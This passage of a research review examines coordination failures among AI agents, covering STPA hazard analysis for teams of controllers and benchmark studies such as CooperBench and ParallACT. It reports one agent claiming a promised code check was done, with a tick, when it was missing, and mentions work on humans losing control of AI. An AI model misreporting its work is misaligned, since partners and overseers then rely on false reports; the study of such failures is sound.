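Kopeikin and colleagues also classify interactions by whether controllers send messages, observe one another, or exchange nothing and rely on prediction. They distinguish controllers developed together from those that first meet in the field. AI agents that different people set to work on the same files belong to the second group and may have no agreed way to exchange plans.

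They applied this framework to 101 interactions in aerospace systems. In their sample, designs not yet in service had more complex interactions than those already in use. They caution that the sample doesn't represent all systems.

### Finding unsafe combinations of actions

Kopeikin's MIT thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024), turned the framework into a method called STPA-Teaming. Standard STPA is used to identify when one controller's action is unsafe, and STPA-Teaming applies the same analysis to combinations of actions.

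Suppose two controllers can each take actions u₁ and u₂. Each controller either takes or doesn't take each action, so there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations. The analyst asks in what circumstances each combination would be hazardous. This can reveal gaps, where neither controller takes a necessary action, and overlaps, where their actions conflict.

The analyst then considers timing. If one controller takes u₁ and the other takes u₂, either action may start or finish before the other starts or finishes, which gives eight orderings to check. For each unsafe combination or ordering, the analyst looks for causes inside each controller, in the nine dynamics and elsewhere in the system.

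The number of combinations grows quickly. With n controllers that can each take m actions, there are 2ⁿᵐ combinations, so three controllers with four actions each give 4,096. Kopeikin wrote an algorithm that uses abstraction to keep the number manageable and automates part of the search.

He tested the method on a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is encouraging, but a second analysis of any system may find something new, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the method. Bishop also used the method in *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System* (2024) to find ways that aircraft could lose a laser link through poor coordination as well as faulty components.

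### An illustration with two AI agents

In a hypothetical example, an online service runs as ten identical copies, each of which can handle 100 requests a second. The service receives 300 requests a second in total. Agent A has to save money by removing spare copies, and agent B has to move another 500 requests a second from an old service to this one. The loss to prevent is failed user requests, and the hazard is load exceeding capacity.

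The agents can each read the load and the number of copies, but they have no link to each other. A decides to keep four copies, which is enough for the current load. B checks that ten copies can handle the extra traffic.

| A removes six copies | B moves the traffic | Load afterwards | Capacity afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 300 | 1,000 | Safe |
| Yes | No | 300 | 400 | Safe |
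| No | Yes | 800 | 1,000 | Safe |
| Yes | Yes | 800 | 400 | Overload |

Each action is safe alone, but together they cause the overload. A gap is also possible if the old service is about to shut down. Both rows in which B does nothing are then unsafe, because the traffic would have nowhere to go.

The overload also depends on timing, and happens if A and B both check before either acts. If A finishes before B checks the capacity, B will see that there isn't enough room. If B finishes before A checks the load, A will keep more copies.

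The same problem can also happen if B moves the traffic gradually. Suppose A checks after B has moved the first 100 requests a second. A sees a load of 400 and keeps five copies, just enough to leave some spare capacity. A's reading is accurate, but the load will soon reach 800. Another reading wouldn't help much unless A also knew B's plan.

The agents could even repeat the mistake. After the overload, A might restore all ten copies while B moves the traffic back. They would then be where they started, and each might try again.

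To avoid these scenarios by predicting each other, the agents would need correct beliefs about several things:

| Agent | What it needs to know about the other | Feedback that would keep this current |
|---|---|---|
| A | Whether B plans to add traffic, how much and when | A notice from B before the move |
| A | How much traffic B still has to move | An update after each step and a notice when B finishes or cancels |
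| A | What capacity B is relying on | The number of copies in B's notice, with the time B read it |
| B | Whether A plans to remove copies, and how many | A notice from A before the change |
| B | Whether A has taken the move into account | A reply that states how many copies A will keep |
| B | How quickly A could add copies again | The start-up time that A last measured |

A designer could remove the need for most of these beliefs with a reservation system. Let n be the number of copies, L the current load and R the traffic that B has reserved room for but not yet moved. The constraint is then

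100 × n ≥ L + R.

B reserves room for 500 requests a second before it starts, so A must keep at least eight copies. As B moves traffic, L rises and R falls by the same amount, so the minimum stays at eight. A real system would also need spare capacity for ordinary growth in demand.

The software that manages the service should enforce this limit and process reservations and reductions one at a time. Otherwise A could check the reservations just before B makes one, and both the reduction and the new reservation would go ahead. The software also has to refuse a reservation if there is too little capacity.

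If B crashes, its reservation would stop A from ever removing the spare copies, so reservations should expire. But B might only be slow, so it has to renew its reservation before each step, and the software should block the step if the renewal fails.

### Analyses of language-model systems

Few analyses seem to apply these methods to language models, and the available ones don't cover teams of equal partners. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to help with safety analysis. The controllers are the model, a layer that validates its output, a voting system, a gate that controls exports and an engineer on call. The hazards include a report that goes out before anyone has resolved its validation errors, and governing rules that change between runs. These resemble the problems of AI agents that work from different versions of the same information,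 but the tool's components have fixed roles and don't negotiate a shared task.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses the approach to study how people might lose control of AI systems. It also makes Leveson's point that a loss can occur even when every component in a control loop works properly.

### What the method leaves open

STPA and its extensions identify possible scenarios but don't estimate how likely they are. This is partly deliberate, since Leveson thinks attempts to calculate the probability of software and management failures have been disappointing. But a designer with a limited budget still has to decide whether to deal first with late messages or with misunderstood ones, and needs failure counts from real systems to do so.

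The results also depend on the analyst's diagram. In the Kubernetes case, a diagram that showed agent A controlling the existing services and agent B controlling the new copy would hide the conflict, unless it also showed that B relied on a version A was about to change. An analyst who doesn't know about a dependency can miss it even after completing every step correctly.

Hazard analysis takes a lot of effort, and teams of AI agents may change members or tasks faster than anyone can update a diagram. To remain useful, the analysis probably has to focus on the parts that stay the same, such as permissions, shared files and message systems.

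Language models also make the controller harder to describe. Engineers can usually inspect the rules a conventional flight computer follows, but they can't tell from inspecting a model what it will do with a given context. Every analysis therefore has to include the scenario in which an agent receives the right feedback but doesn't use it, which happened often with the models Liu and colleagues tested. Better messages can't rule this out, so where the harm would be serious, software outside the agents has to enforce the constraint.

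## Experiments with coding agents that must merge their work

Software development is a good setting for collecting the failure counts that hazard analysis lacks, because researchers can combine two agents' code and test whether it works. Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this with pairs of language-model agents in *CooperBench*, which they first released in January and revised for a conference in October.

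### The CooperBench tasks

CooperBench contains 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries in Python, TypeScript, Go and Rust. In each task, two agents start from the same version of a library, and each has to add a different feature. One program can have both features, but the agents may interfere with each other's work while adding them. The features are small, with reference solutions that change about 52 lines on average, usually in one or two files.

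Each agent works in its own copy of the code and can't see its partner's copy. The agents can message each other freely. New messages appear automatically in the recipient's context, so neither agent has to check for them.

When both agents finish, the researchers merge the two copies with Git, the standard software for tracking and combining changes to code. If both agents have changed the same block of lines, Git reports a merge conflict and leaves the user to choose which lines to keep. The researchers then try keeping both agents' lines. If the result still fails, they have a small language model resolve the conflict. The pair succeeds if the merged code passes the tests for both features. As a baseline, a single agent adds both features.

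### How much pairs lose

Khatua and colleagues tested five models from 2025.

| Model | Tasks solved by one agent | Tasks solved by a pair | Pair's total as a share of the single agent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 | 183 | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 | 168 | 55% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 | 91 | 39% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 141 | 87 | 62% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 41 | 30 | 73% |

The January version summarizes this loss in two ways. Its text reports that pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeed about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of a single agent. These figures are rounded and cover only the two strongest models, for which the counts above give paired success rates of 28% and 26%, and losses of 42% and 45%. Its abstract reports an average drop of 30% across models. The counts suggest a larger drop, since the five models together solved 1,039 tasks alone and 558 in pairs, which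 is 46% fewer. Adjusted for task difficulty, the loss is 41%. The October abstract gives the drop as "at least 30%", which fits these numbers better.

The loss was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. Khatua and colleagues suggest that easy tasks leave agents with effort to spare for coordination. On the hardest tasks, a single agent usually fails too, so working in a pair can't lower the success rate much. Skill at coding didn't predict skill at coordination. MiniMax-M2 ranked in the middle when working alone but lost the most in a pair. With only five models, this pattern could easily be a coincidence.

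A pair might also fail because one agent can't write its own feature. The October version addresses this by looking at tasks where each agent can write its feature alone. On these tasks, the best models still failed about half the time as a pair.

That version also adds a human baseline. Pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three out of ten. For contrast with the agents, the January abstract had offered only the general observation that human teams usually get more done when they add members. The new comparison is much more useful because it suggests that two parties who can't see each other's work can do the tasks. However, the abstract doesn't give the number of developers. People who merge code for a living also bring conventions and habits to the task, so we can't tell from the result which of their skills the agents lack.

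On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. These tasks must have been easier than most, given how well the pairs did. Some of the decline is to be expected if each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. If features succeeded or failed independently, a rate of 68.6% for two would imply about 57% for three and 47% for four. The measured rates were lower, perhaps because agents had trouble keeping track of more partners, but 46 tasks are too few to measure this extra loss precisely.

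### Agreeing where to edit and what to build

The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, divided about equally between plans, questions and updates. To test whether messaging helped, Khatua and colleagues ran the same tasks without it. Messaging significantly reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models. It didn't significantly improve the success rate, which averaged 17.1% with messaging and 17.6% without.

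The results at each merging stage help explain this. With an ordinary Git merge, GPT-5 pairs succeeded in 20.4% of tasks with messages and 13.9% without. When the researchers also tried keeping both agents' lines, the rates were 26.6% with messages and 26.7% without. So the messages had mostly prevented conflicts that a simple rule could repair afterwards.

Khatua and colleagues distinguish *spatial* coordination (agreeing where in the code each agent will edit) from *semantic* coordination (agreeing what the code should do). They illustrate the difference with a task from Jinja2, a library for filling in templates. Its groupby function sorts items into groups, such as users by city. Agent 1 had to add a case_sensitive option, which decides whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same city. Agent 2 had to add an option to reverse the order of the groups. Both agents had to add their options to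 the function's parameter list, so they had to coordinate.

The two agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers and who would edit first. To avoid a conflict, agent 2 included both options in its version. But its status message gave the default for case_sensitive as True, when it should have been False. Agent 1 had mentioned that the default should match an existing function, but neither agent confirmed the value, and the pair failed.

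Agent 2's status message showed what it had understood. Agent 1 knew enough to correct agent 2, as the junior anaesthetist had corrected his senior, but didn't react.

The instructions may have contributed to the problem. They told the agents to prevent merge conflicts and to give exact files and line ranges. They also asked each agent to share its approach early, but didn't ask the two to agree on names, default values or behaviour. Khatua and colleagues report that improving the prompt brought only marginal gains, but the revisions they describe mainly addressed late coordination, overlapping edits and missing status updates. A prompt that asked each agent to state what its partner's code would do might have had a different effect.

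When an agent sent a plan in its first message, 29.4% of runs had a merge conflict, compared with 51.5% of other runs. The difference appeared in seven of eight groups of tasks sorted by difficulty, so easier tasks probably don't explain all of it. But this is only a correlation, since nobody randomly assigned agents to plan first. Stronger models may plan early and also avoid conflicts for other reasons. Runs without conflicts also had about two plans for every question, while runs with conflicts had 1.3. Khatua and colleagues take this to mean that agents ask more questions when they are already struggling.

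In the successful runs, agents sometimes divided the work by role or by lines of code, and each explicitly accepted the division. Sometimes one agent offered two complete plans that specified what both agents would do, so its partner only had to choose one. These exchanges were rare, and the prompt didn't ask for them.

### Expectation, commitment and communication

To find out why pairs failed, Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs, including the messages and the merged code, and sorted the causes into three groups.

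| Cause | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | One agent clearly described its work, but the other acted as if that work weren't happening |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent didn't do what it had promised |
| Communication | 26% | The agents didn't tell each other what they needed to know, or left questions unanswered |

In the paper's example of an expectation failure, agent A told agent B that it would edit prompts.py and call B's function get_global_filters(). B told A exactly where it would insert GLOBAL_FILTERS. But A went ahead as if B's code wouldn't exist, and the merge failed.

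Here, unlike in the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown, the agent had the information it needed and didn't use it. Another message from B would probably have helped little unless it changed how A reasoned about the merged program.

In a second case, one agent renamed a function from edit_file to edit_files, changed it to accept several files at once, and told its partner. The partner replied that it would continue from the state it could see, which still contained the old function. After the merge, the partner's code received a list where it expected a single filename, and the program failed. The partner had an accurate picture of its own copy, but its code had to work in the merged program, which neither agent could see and each had to infer from its own copy and the other's messages.

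In the commitment example, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported it as done, with a tick beside it, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner had relied on the report and had no way to inspect the first agent's copy. In the communication example, one agent asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and never got an answer, so both carried on with assumptions that might not match.

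These percentages are rough. With 50 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 29% to 56% for a share of 42%, and about 16% to 40% for a share of 26%. The intervals overlap, so another sample could rank the causes differently. The categories can also overlap within a single run. If one agent breaks a promise that the other relied on, the second agent also has a false expectation, even though the first one caused it. Khatua and colleagues used GPT-5 to label the visible symptoms of failure across all the failed runs, and human experts agreed with it in 48 of 50 cases. That check covered only symptoms, such as duplicated work or a missing change, so the causes still rest on the researchers' reading of each run.

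### The verification and trust hypothesis

Khatua and colleagues suspect that training contributes to expectation failures. Developers train models to be cautious about claims they can't check, because a user may be trying to mislead them. But agents working in separate copies of the code have to trust each other's reports. If a partner reports that it has added a function at line 50, an agent trained to be cautious may look for the function in its own copy, fail to find it, and continue as if it didn't exist.

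The paper doesn't test this hypothesis. A simpler explanation is that models give too much weight to the files in front of them, no matter who supplies the correction. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested often kept to an outdated reading despite a warning, even though they had no partner to distrust.

More trust would also cause errors. About a third of the failures came from promises an agent didn't keep, and a partner that believed every report would have been wrong in those cases. An agent needs some way to tell which reports to believe. This is one argument for commitments a partner can check.

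Researchers could test the hypothesis by letting the agents in some pairs inspect each other's work and seeing whether expectation failures become rarer. CooperBench's software now has an option for agents to collaborate through Git. The October abstract lists a new kind of failure, in which agents have trouble using version control tools to coordinate in real time. So agents may still fail when evidence is available, but this doesn't refute the hypothesis, because an agent that can't use the tools properly never sees the evidence.

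In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), Zhu says he expected models that speak English to coordinate more closely. Their fluency often hid the failures. In one exchange, an agent warned its partner that adding both the section header and the first agent's code would create a conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including that code. The merged program contained the partner's faulty version. The researchers think better prompts won't solve such problems and developers will have to train models to collaborate.

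### Later scores on CooperBench

Later work suggests that the system in which the agents work also matters. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets agents propose working rules after repeated problems, for example that someone must review every change to a shared interface. Once a rule passes validation and approval, software applies it to later work. Pairs using Relic solved 371 of 469 CooperBench tasks (79.1%).

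On 47 tasks where every arrangement used the same model, Relic pairs solved 28 and a single agent solved 26. Pairs in the standard CooperBench arrangement did worse than the single agent, as they had in January. A difference of two tasks could be due to chance, so this result doesn't show that pairs can beat one agent, but it suggests that much of the loss from working in pairs can be avoided without retraining the model.

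The 79.1% score isn't directly comparable with the January scores because Du and colleagues excluded 183 tasks, 28% of the benchmark, as broken. If those tasks were unsolvable, the January success rates were too low for both pairs and single agents, but the ratio between them would be unaffected. The scoring may also have changed. According to CooperBench's later documentation, the software runs each feature's tests on the individual agents' changes. An agent could pass such a test even if its code didn't fit with its partner's, so a high score would be weaker evidence of coordination than a working merge.

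Du and colleagues also tested whether rules help agents that had no part in making them. New agents passed 25.4% of a set of behavioural checks without any inherited rules, 34.6% with the rules as text, and 41.2% when software also applied them. The agents could read the same rules in the last two conditions, so the further gain came from having software apply the rules instead of relying on each agent to remember and follow them.

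Teams of agents do not always do worse than a single agent. In *TeamBench* (2026), which gives agents separate roles, teams improved results when single agents struggled and worsened them when single agents already did well. Its 40 sessions with human participants also showed that people in teams put more effort into coordinating information that was missing across roles. Coordination takes effort for people too, although they seem to gain more from it than agents do in CooperBench.

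### Newer models and conflicting requests

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest follow-up with newer models. Its agents work for different developers and may not know about each other, so by Klein's criteria their work isn't fully joint activity.

Their benchmark, ParallACT, has 155 tasks of two types:

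- In the 70 complementary tasks, each agent builds one side of a connection. For example, one agent's function may return a list while the other agent's code expects a dictionary, a different kind of data structure. The changes merge cleanly, but the program doesn't work.
- In the 85 contradictory tasks, both agents have to change the same code in ways that clash. One developer might want a list sorted without regard to capital letters, and another might want it in descending order. A single program can do both, but simply combining two separate solutions fails. The researchers checked for each task that a joint solution exists.

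Mediratta and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 of the tasks, a mixture of both types. They also ran three open-weight models on all 155, each in two coding tools. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the final code met both developers' requirements.

| Arrangement | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open models, contradictory | Open models, complementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
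| One agent with both requirements | 62 | 86 | 60 | 72 |
| Two agents in turn | 54 | 77 | 60 | 71 |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16 | 57 | 19 | 53 |
| Two at once, aware but unable to communicate | 26 | 60 | 19 | 58 |
| Two at once, with messages | 20 | 63 | 24 | 66 |
| Two at once, with messages at set checkpoints | 22 | 71 | 27 | 64 |
| Two at once, with messages and the partner's requirement | 56 | 83 | 48 | 71 |

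Newer models therefore still suffer a large loss from working at the same time. Knowing that a partner exists didn't significantly help Opus 4.8, and messages brought small gains at a higher cost. On contradictory tasks, its pairs with messages used 1.42 times as many tokens as a single agent, weighted by price. The best version of messaging for Opus 4.8, which gave each agent an inbox and asked for regular checkpoints, reached 32% on contradictory tasks, about half the single agent's rate.

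The last row shows the largest improvement among agents working at the same time. Opus 4.8's score on contradictory tasks rose from 20% to 56% when each agent also received its partner's requirement word for word, which agents with ordinary messaging could have asked for. The researchers also told the agents to solve both problems together, so either agent could try to write the whole solution itself. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from knowing the partner's goal and how much came from taking responsibility for it.

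Opus 4.8 agents working at once reached only 38% on contradictory tasks, even when they could check their code against the tests for their own requirement, while a single agent with all the tests reached 98%. In 92% of the single agent's failures, its code didn't meet the requirements. When two agents worked at once on contradictory tasks, 58% of failures involved two changes that each passed their own tests but didn't work in any combination. On complementary tasks, the changes merged successfully in 53% of failures but were inconsistent about a name, a function's parameters or the shape of the data. This is the same gap that appeared in CooperBench between agreeing on where to make changes and agreeing on what those changes should be.

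The agents' messages were often about the right topics. The more common failure was not acting on them in time, and some agents never read them. This is partly because ParallACT's agents have to check for messages, while CooperBench's receive them automatically. But both studies also found problems after messages had arrived. In ParallACT, agents sometimes agreed on a correct joint design and then failed because each left the merging to the other, or because both avoided the shared code. Others created new conflicts by changing small details of style, such as variable names or quotation marks. Khatua and colleagues had found agents that didn't keep their commitments, whereas Mediratta and colleagues often saw agents try to keep theirs and still fail.

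### What changes when agents take turns

Both benchmarks isolate agents that work at the same time. In the second row of the ParallACT table, the agents work in sequence instead, and agent B starts from agent A's finished code. This raised Opus 4.8's success on contradictory tasks from 16% to 54% with almost the same token use, and the open models did as well as a single agent. B no longer has to predict what A will write, because A's decisions are already in the files. Giving both agents a second turn used many more tokens and brought no significant improvement.

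Taking turns isn't practical for large groups, since each agent would have to wait for all the others. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) proposes a compromise that treats coordination as a scheduling problem, in which a planner gives the agents separate parts of the code and decides the order of merging. But someone first has to work out which parts each task will affect, and doing this automatically remains an open problem. Separate parts can also depend on each other, as in the Kubernetes case.

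Seeing a partner's earlier edits can also make agents more likely to undo them. In some ParallACT runs, agents who took turns could see the edit history as well as the current files, and overwriting rose from 15% to 30% of hand-offs. The transcripts suggest that agents judged their partner's edits against their own requirement and replaced them as failed attempts to meet it. Without the history, they sometimes treated the same code as existing behaviour and extended it. With the history, agents could see which changes their partner had made, but they still didn't know that those changes served a different request.

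## Experiments that vary what agents know about their partners

Extra information about a partner can do harm, as the edit histories in ParallACT showed, so the kind of information an agent receives matters. Several research groups have studied this by switching one kind of partner information on or off, or by splitting the facts of a task between agents to see whether the agents could combine them.

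### Two household agents that cannot talk

Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, simulated homes in which a robot and a "human" do chores together, such as moving plates from the dining table to the kitchen. A language model controls each one, so the human is an AI agent too. Both know the rooms and furniture from the start but have to find the objects, and each sees only what is in its field of view. Both can carry things, but only the human can clean, fill or pour things or switch them on or off. They can't send each other messages.

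The researchers switched three things on and off:

- Seeing the partner's state. While the agents are in the same room, each receives a short description of what the other is visibly doing, such as "Walking in hallway_1". It also sees what the partner sees at that moment.
- Sharing object knowledge. While the agents are in the same room, the software brings their records of where objects are into line. It doesn't label which facts came from the partner.
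- Predicting the next action. Before an agent chooses its own action, it has to write down what its partner will do next.

They ran all eight combinations with four planners (the language models that choose the actions), each on 1,000 tasks. In the table, wasted effort is the ratio of unnecessary rearrangements to all actions. The last column gives the success rate when the agents also had to predict.

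| Planner | Partner information | Success (%) | Steps | Wasted effort (%) | Success with prediction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 60.9 | 4,214 | 62.3 | 55.0 |
| | Objects | 54.3 | 4,914 | 69.6 | 56.2 |
| | State | 58.8 | 4,022 | 58.5 | 56.6 |
| | Both | 62.3 | 3,781 | 58.5 | 57.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 76.0 | 3,056 | 39.4 | 72.9 |
| | Objects | 76.9 | 3,041 | 43.0 | 72.1 |
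| | State | 76.2 | 3,425 | 36.5 | 72.5 |
| | Both | 77.5 | 3,095 | 36.5 | 72.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | None | 80.4 | 4,118 | 44.3 | 76.0 |
| | Objects | 79.9 | 3,081 | 38.2 | 75.8 |
| | State | 81.2 | 3,193 | 33.0 | 79.1 |
| | Both | 81.1 | 2,911 | 33.3 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | None | 82.3 | 3,857 | 38.2 | 75.2 |
| | Objects | 82.2 | 2,951 | 34.8 | 75.6 |
| | State | 83.6 | 3,112 | 28.1 | 78.4 |
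| | Both | 82.4 | 2,794 | 27.5 | 80.0 |

Seeing the partner's state reduced wasted effort for every planner, by 10 to 11 points for the two strongest. Sharing object knowledge hardly changed how often the three stronger planners succeeded, but it shortened Gemini's tasks by 25% and DeepSeek's by 23%. An agent can avoid fetching a cup it sees its partner picking up, and it can stop searching once it learns where the cups are. For Gemini and DeepSeek, either kind of information alone brought most of the time saving, and adding the other helped only a little.

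The weakest planner, Llama 8B, did worst when it had object knowledge without the partner's state. Its success fell by 6.6 points, three times the standard error of a difference between two runs. Szlatincsán and colleagues suspect that it couldn't tell who had moved things. For example, when an agent's record shows that a plate is now in the kitchen, an agent that saw its partner carrying the plate knows that someone is already doing that chore. Otherwise, it can't explain the change. The researchers didn't test this, but could easily do so by labelling each shared fact with its source.

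One experiment tested whether the agents wasted effort because they didn't know where things were. When both Llama planners had a complete and current record of every object, tasks took 43% fewer steps, but about 94% of the smaller model's wasted effort and 86% of the larger model's remained. Most of the duplicated work therefore came from a failure to coordinate rather than from missing knowledge about the house.

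The robot completed more than half the subtasks in every run, but it usually finished first and left the human working alone, a difference that averages for the pair don't show. The human probably finished later because someone has to carry an object to the right place before the human can clean or fill it. Partner information saved time mainly by shortening the period when the human worked alone.

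The simulator supplied every observation without error, carried out each action perfectly and passed object records between agents instantly. A real robot would have to work out from camera images what its partner was doing, so it would probably gain less from seeing its partner and sharing records. The researchers also ran each combination only once, so differences of a point or two are unreliable.

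### Recognising an action and anticipating the next one

Asking the agents to predict each other lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 2.1 to 7.1 points. If prediction made no difference and the comparisons were independent, a split this uneven would occur about one time in 2,000. The one exception was Llama 8B with object knowledge alone, where the success rate rose by an amount small enough to be chance. Prediction also lowered success in all four comparisons where agents had complete object records.

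The agents did mention their partner more often with the instruction, in 55–100% of planning steps compared with 10–53% without it. Frequent mentions of a partner in a transcript are therefore weak evidence that the agents are coordinating well.

The measured accuracy of the predictions depends on how they are scored. The agents' actions take different lengths of time, so one agent is usually in the middle of an action when the other makes its prediction. Suppose the human is walking to a table to put down a cup, and the robot sees this and predicts "walk to the table". A lenient score counts the prediction as correct because it matches the current action, while a strict score requires the next action, putting down the cup.

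Only the strict score measures anticipation. Anyone who can see the human walking can name the action, but the robot needs to know what comes next to keep that spot on the table free. Similarly, in the Kubernetes case, B might have recognised that A was looking for faulty services without knowing that A was about to replace the version B was copying.

Strict scoring reduced accuracy on the type of action by 36.5% on average. The best results under strict scoring were 35.4% for the robot and 33.3% for the human, both with Llama 70B. Seeing the partner's state improved this model's predictions by about 14 points under lenient scoring, but by only half as much under strict scoring. When the agents had complete object records, seeing the partner's state raised the lenient score by 7 to 9 points but didn't raise the strict score. Naming the right object was harder still. Even under lenient scoring,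 between about a third and a half of the predictions with the right type of action named the wrong main object or place, depending on the planner and the information it had.

The researchers think that agents commit themselves too early, leaving a chore undone because they expect their partner to do it. In 11 of the 16 comparisons, agents who predicted wasted less effort, which fits this explanation. A simple calculation shows why it could be costly. Let a be the probability that the partner really will do the chore, w the effort saved by skipping it and L the loss if nobody does it. Skipping is worthwhile only if

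a × w > (1 − a) × L.

If a is 0.35, L would have to be less than about half of w. But one missing chore makes the whole task fail, so L is usually much larger than w.

Asking for predictions also lengthened the instructions, which now described the partner's possible actions, and the prediction had to share a limit of 250 generated tokens with the agent's reasoning and its own action. Each prediction stayed in the agent's context, where a wrong one could mislead it later. So the experiment shows that asking for predictions this way does harm, but not that accurate predictions would. DeepSeek's loss shrank from 7.1 points with no partner information to 2.4 with both kinds, as its predictions became more accurate. Szlatincsán and colleagues recommend that robots confirm a prediction by observation before acting on it.

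### Systems that gain from structured beliefs

Two other systems ask agents to model their partners and report better results. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration*, built CoBel-World, which also uses untrained language models in simulated homes, but lets them talk. It works in four steps:

1. The agents propose and revise a shared set of rules about the task and what each agent can do.
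2. Each agent records what it believes about the world and what its partner believes. If Bob reports an apple in the bedroom, Alice records that Bob believes the apple is there.
3. Each agent predicts how the world may change and what its partner is likely to plan.
4. The agent checks for trouble, such as a fact that only one of them knows or a plan for both to search the same room. If it finds any, it sends the missing fact and its own intention. Otherwise it gets on with its work.

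The researchers compared CoBel-World with CoELA, whose agents write messages at fixed points, and CaPo, whose agents discuss over several rounds after certain events. The table gives the average percentage of target objects the agents delivered in one of the two test environments.

| Language model | CoELA | CaPo | CoBel-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 77.2 | 64.6 | 84.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 62.9 | 57.1 | 79.7 |
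| GPT-4o | 80.7 | 79.4 | 85.1 |

Across both environments, CoBel-World reports 64–79% less communication than the strongest alternative and 4–28% greater efficiency. Some of the alternatives were weak, however. Two agents running a conventional planner, with no language model, delivered 75.8%, more than either alternative did with DeepSeek. CoBel-World also changes how agents store information and when they talk, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of predicting the partner.

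Chen, Liu and Amato (2026), in *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, trained agents instead. They gave each language model a small additional network, the belief encoder. At every turn, the encoder receives a structured summary of what the agent has seen and been told, updates its memory and passes a compressed version to the language model. During training, a second network, the critic, receives both agents' summaries and estimates how well the pair will do. After training, the agents work without the critic, each using only its own information.

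During training, the encoder also has to predict hidden facts about the task, such as which pillars can safely support a bridge. It must also predict the partner's type of action from four categories, such as "communicate" or "gather". The software can check these predictions because it has a complete record of each finished attempt. After training, the agents no longer need to make these predictions explicitly.

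Chen and colleagues compared this with the same kind of training without the encoder. The table gives results for pairs based on Qwen3-4B, a small language model. These are answer scores for the two search tasks and success rates for the other tasks.

| Task | Test cases | No encoder | Encoder predicts partner | Encoder predicts task facts | Encoder predicts both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather resources | 7 | 78.4 | 83.7 | 88.9 | 92.8 |
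| Build a bridge | 3 | 80.6 | 89.3 | 84.8 | 94.4 |
| Search in two languages | 30 | 45.1 | 50.9 | 51.6 | 53.2 |
| Combine texts and tables | 15 | 47.6 | 49.4 | 53.3 | 58.5 |
| Operate a phone | 15 | 59.2 | 64.5 | 70.4 | 77.5 |
| Organise files | 13 | 58.9 | 64.6 | 71.2 | 73.0 |

The last two columns come closest to isolating the value of predicting the partner. Adding this prediction to the task facts raised every score, by 1.6 to 9.6 points. Adding task facts to an encoder that already predicted the partner raised scores by 2.3 to 13 points. This gain was the larger of the two except on the bridge, where the agents build towards each other from opposite sides.

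With so few test cases, even averages over five training runs are unreliable. The bridge scores come from three maps. In the two-language search, a single trained agent scored 51.9, so the best pair did only slightly better. The agents with encoders also received information in a more convenient form, which may explain part of the difference between the third column and the others.

### Training, task or communication

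Modelling the partner helped in two studies, but predicting the partner hurt in the third. Training could explain some of this apparent conflict. Chen and colleagues' agents learned from repeated attempts at each task how much weight to give their beliefs, while the household agents used their guesses without any practice. But the models in CoBel-World had no such training either, so training can't be the whole explanation.

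The type of task explains even less of the difference between the two untrained systems, because both systems find and move objects in simulated homes. Task type may matter more to the results of Chen and colleagues, who designed tasks that neither agent can complete alone. In their file task, one agent can only read and the other can only write, so the reader has to judge what the writer still needs to know. In the household tasks, by contrast, an agent could often do a chore without thinking about its partner.

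The explanation that best fits all three results is that some agents could communicate and others couldn't. In CoBel-World, an agent that suspects a conflict can send a message to resolve it before acting. Chen and colleagues' agents can also pass facts to each other. The agents in *Observe, Share, or Predict?* couldn't check a guess by asking, so a wrong prediction went uncorrected until they saw something that contradicted it. If this explanation is right, predictions help agents more when they decide what to say than when they decide what they can leave undone.

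Nobody has tested this directly. A good experiment would keep the same household tasks and planners, but let some pairs ask one short question whenever their prediction affected their next action. If communication is the explanation, prediction should help those pairs or at least stop hurting them. The experiment would also need pairs that could ask a question but had no prediction, since talking might help by itself.

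### A maze split between two agents

Household agents can often see the facts they need by walking into another room, but in other tasks an agent can get some of the information only from its partner. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) studied this with six-by-six mazes. Two agents each received a copy of the maze with about half the squares hidden, and the two copies together showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move but could talk however they liked.

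The researchers first tested each model alone, with the complete maze and then with both partial copies. This shows whether it can solve the maze and whether it can combine the two copies when it has them. Then they paired it with a copy of itself. They scored the result as

(a − b) / a,

where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance still left from the last valid position. If the route takes eight steps and the agents stop two steps short, they score 0.75.

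Half of the 32 models solved the complete maze almost every time. About a third did significantly worse when they had to combine two partial copies of the maze by themselves. Nearly all did worse in a pair than alone, which Davidson and colleagues call the collaboration gap. The gap was particularly large for distilled models, which are small models that developers train to imitate larger ones.

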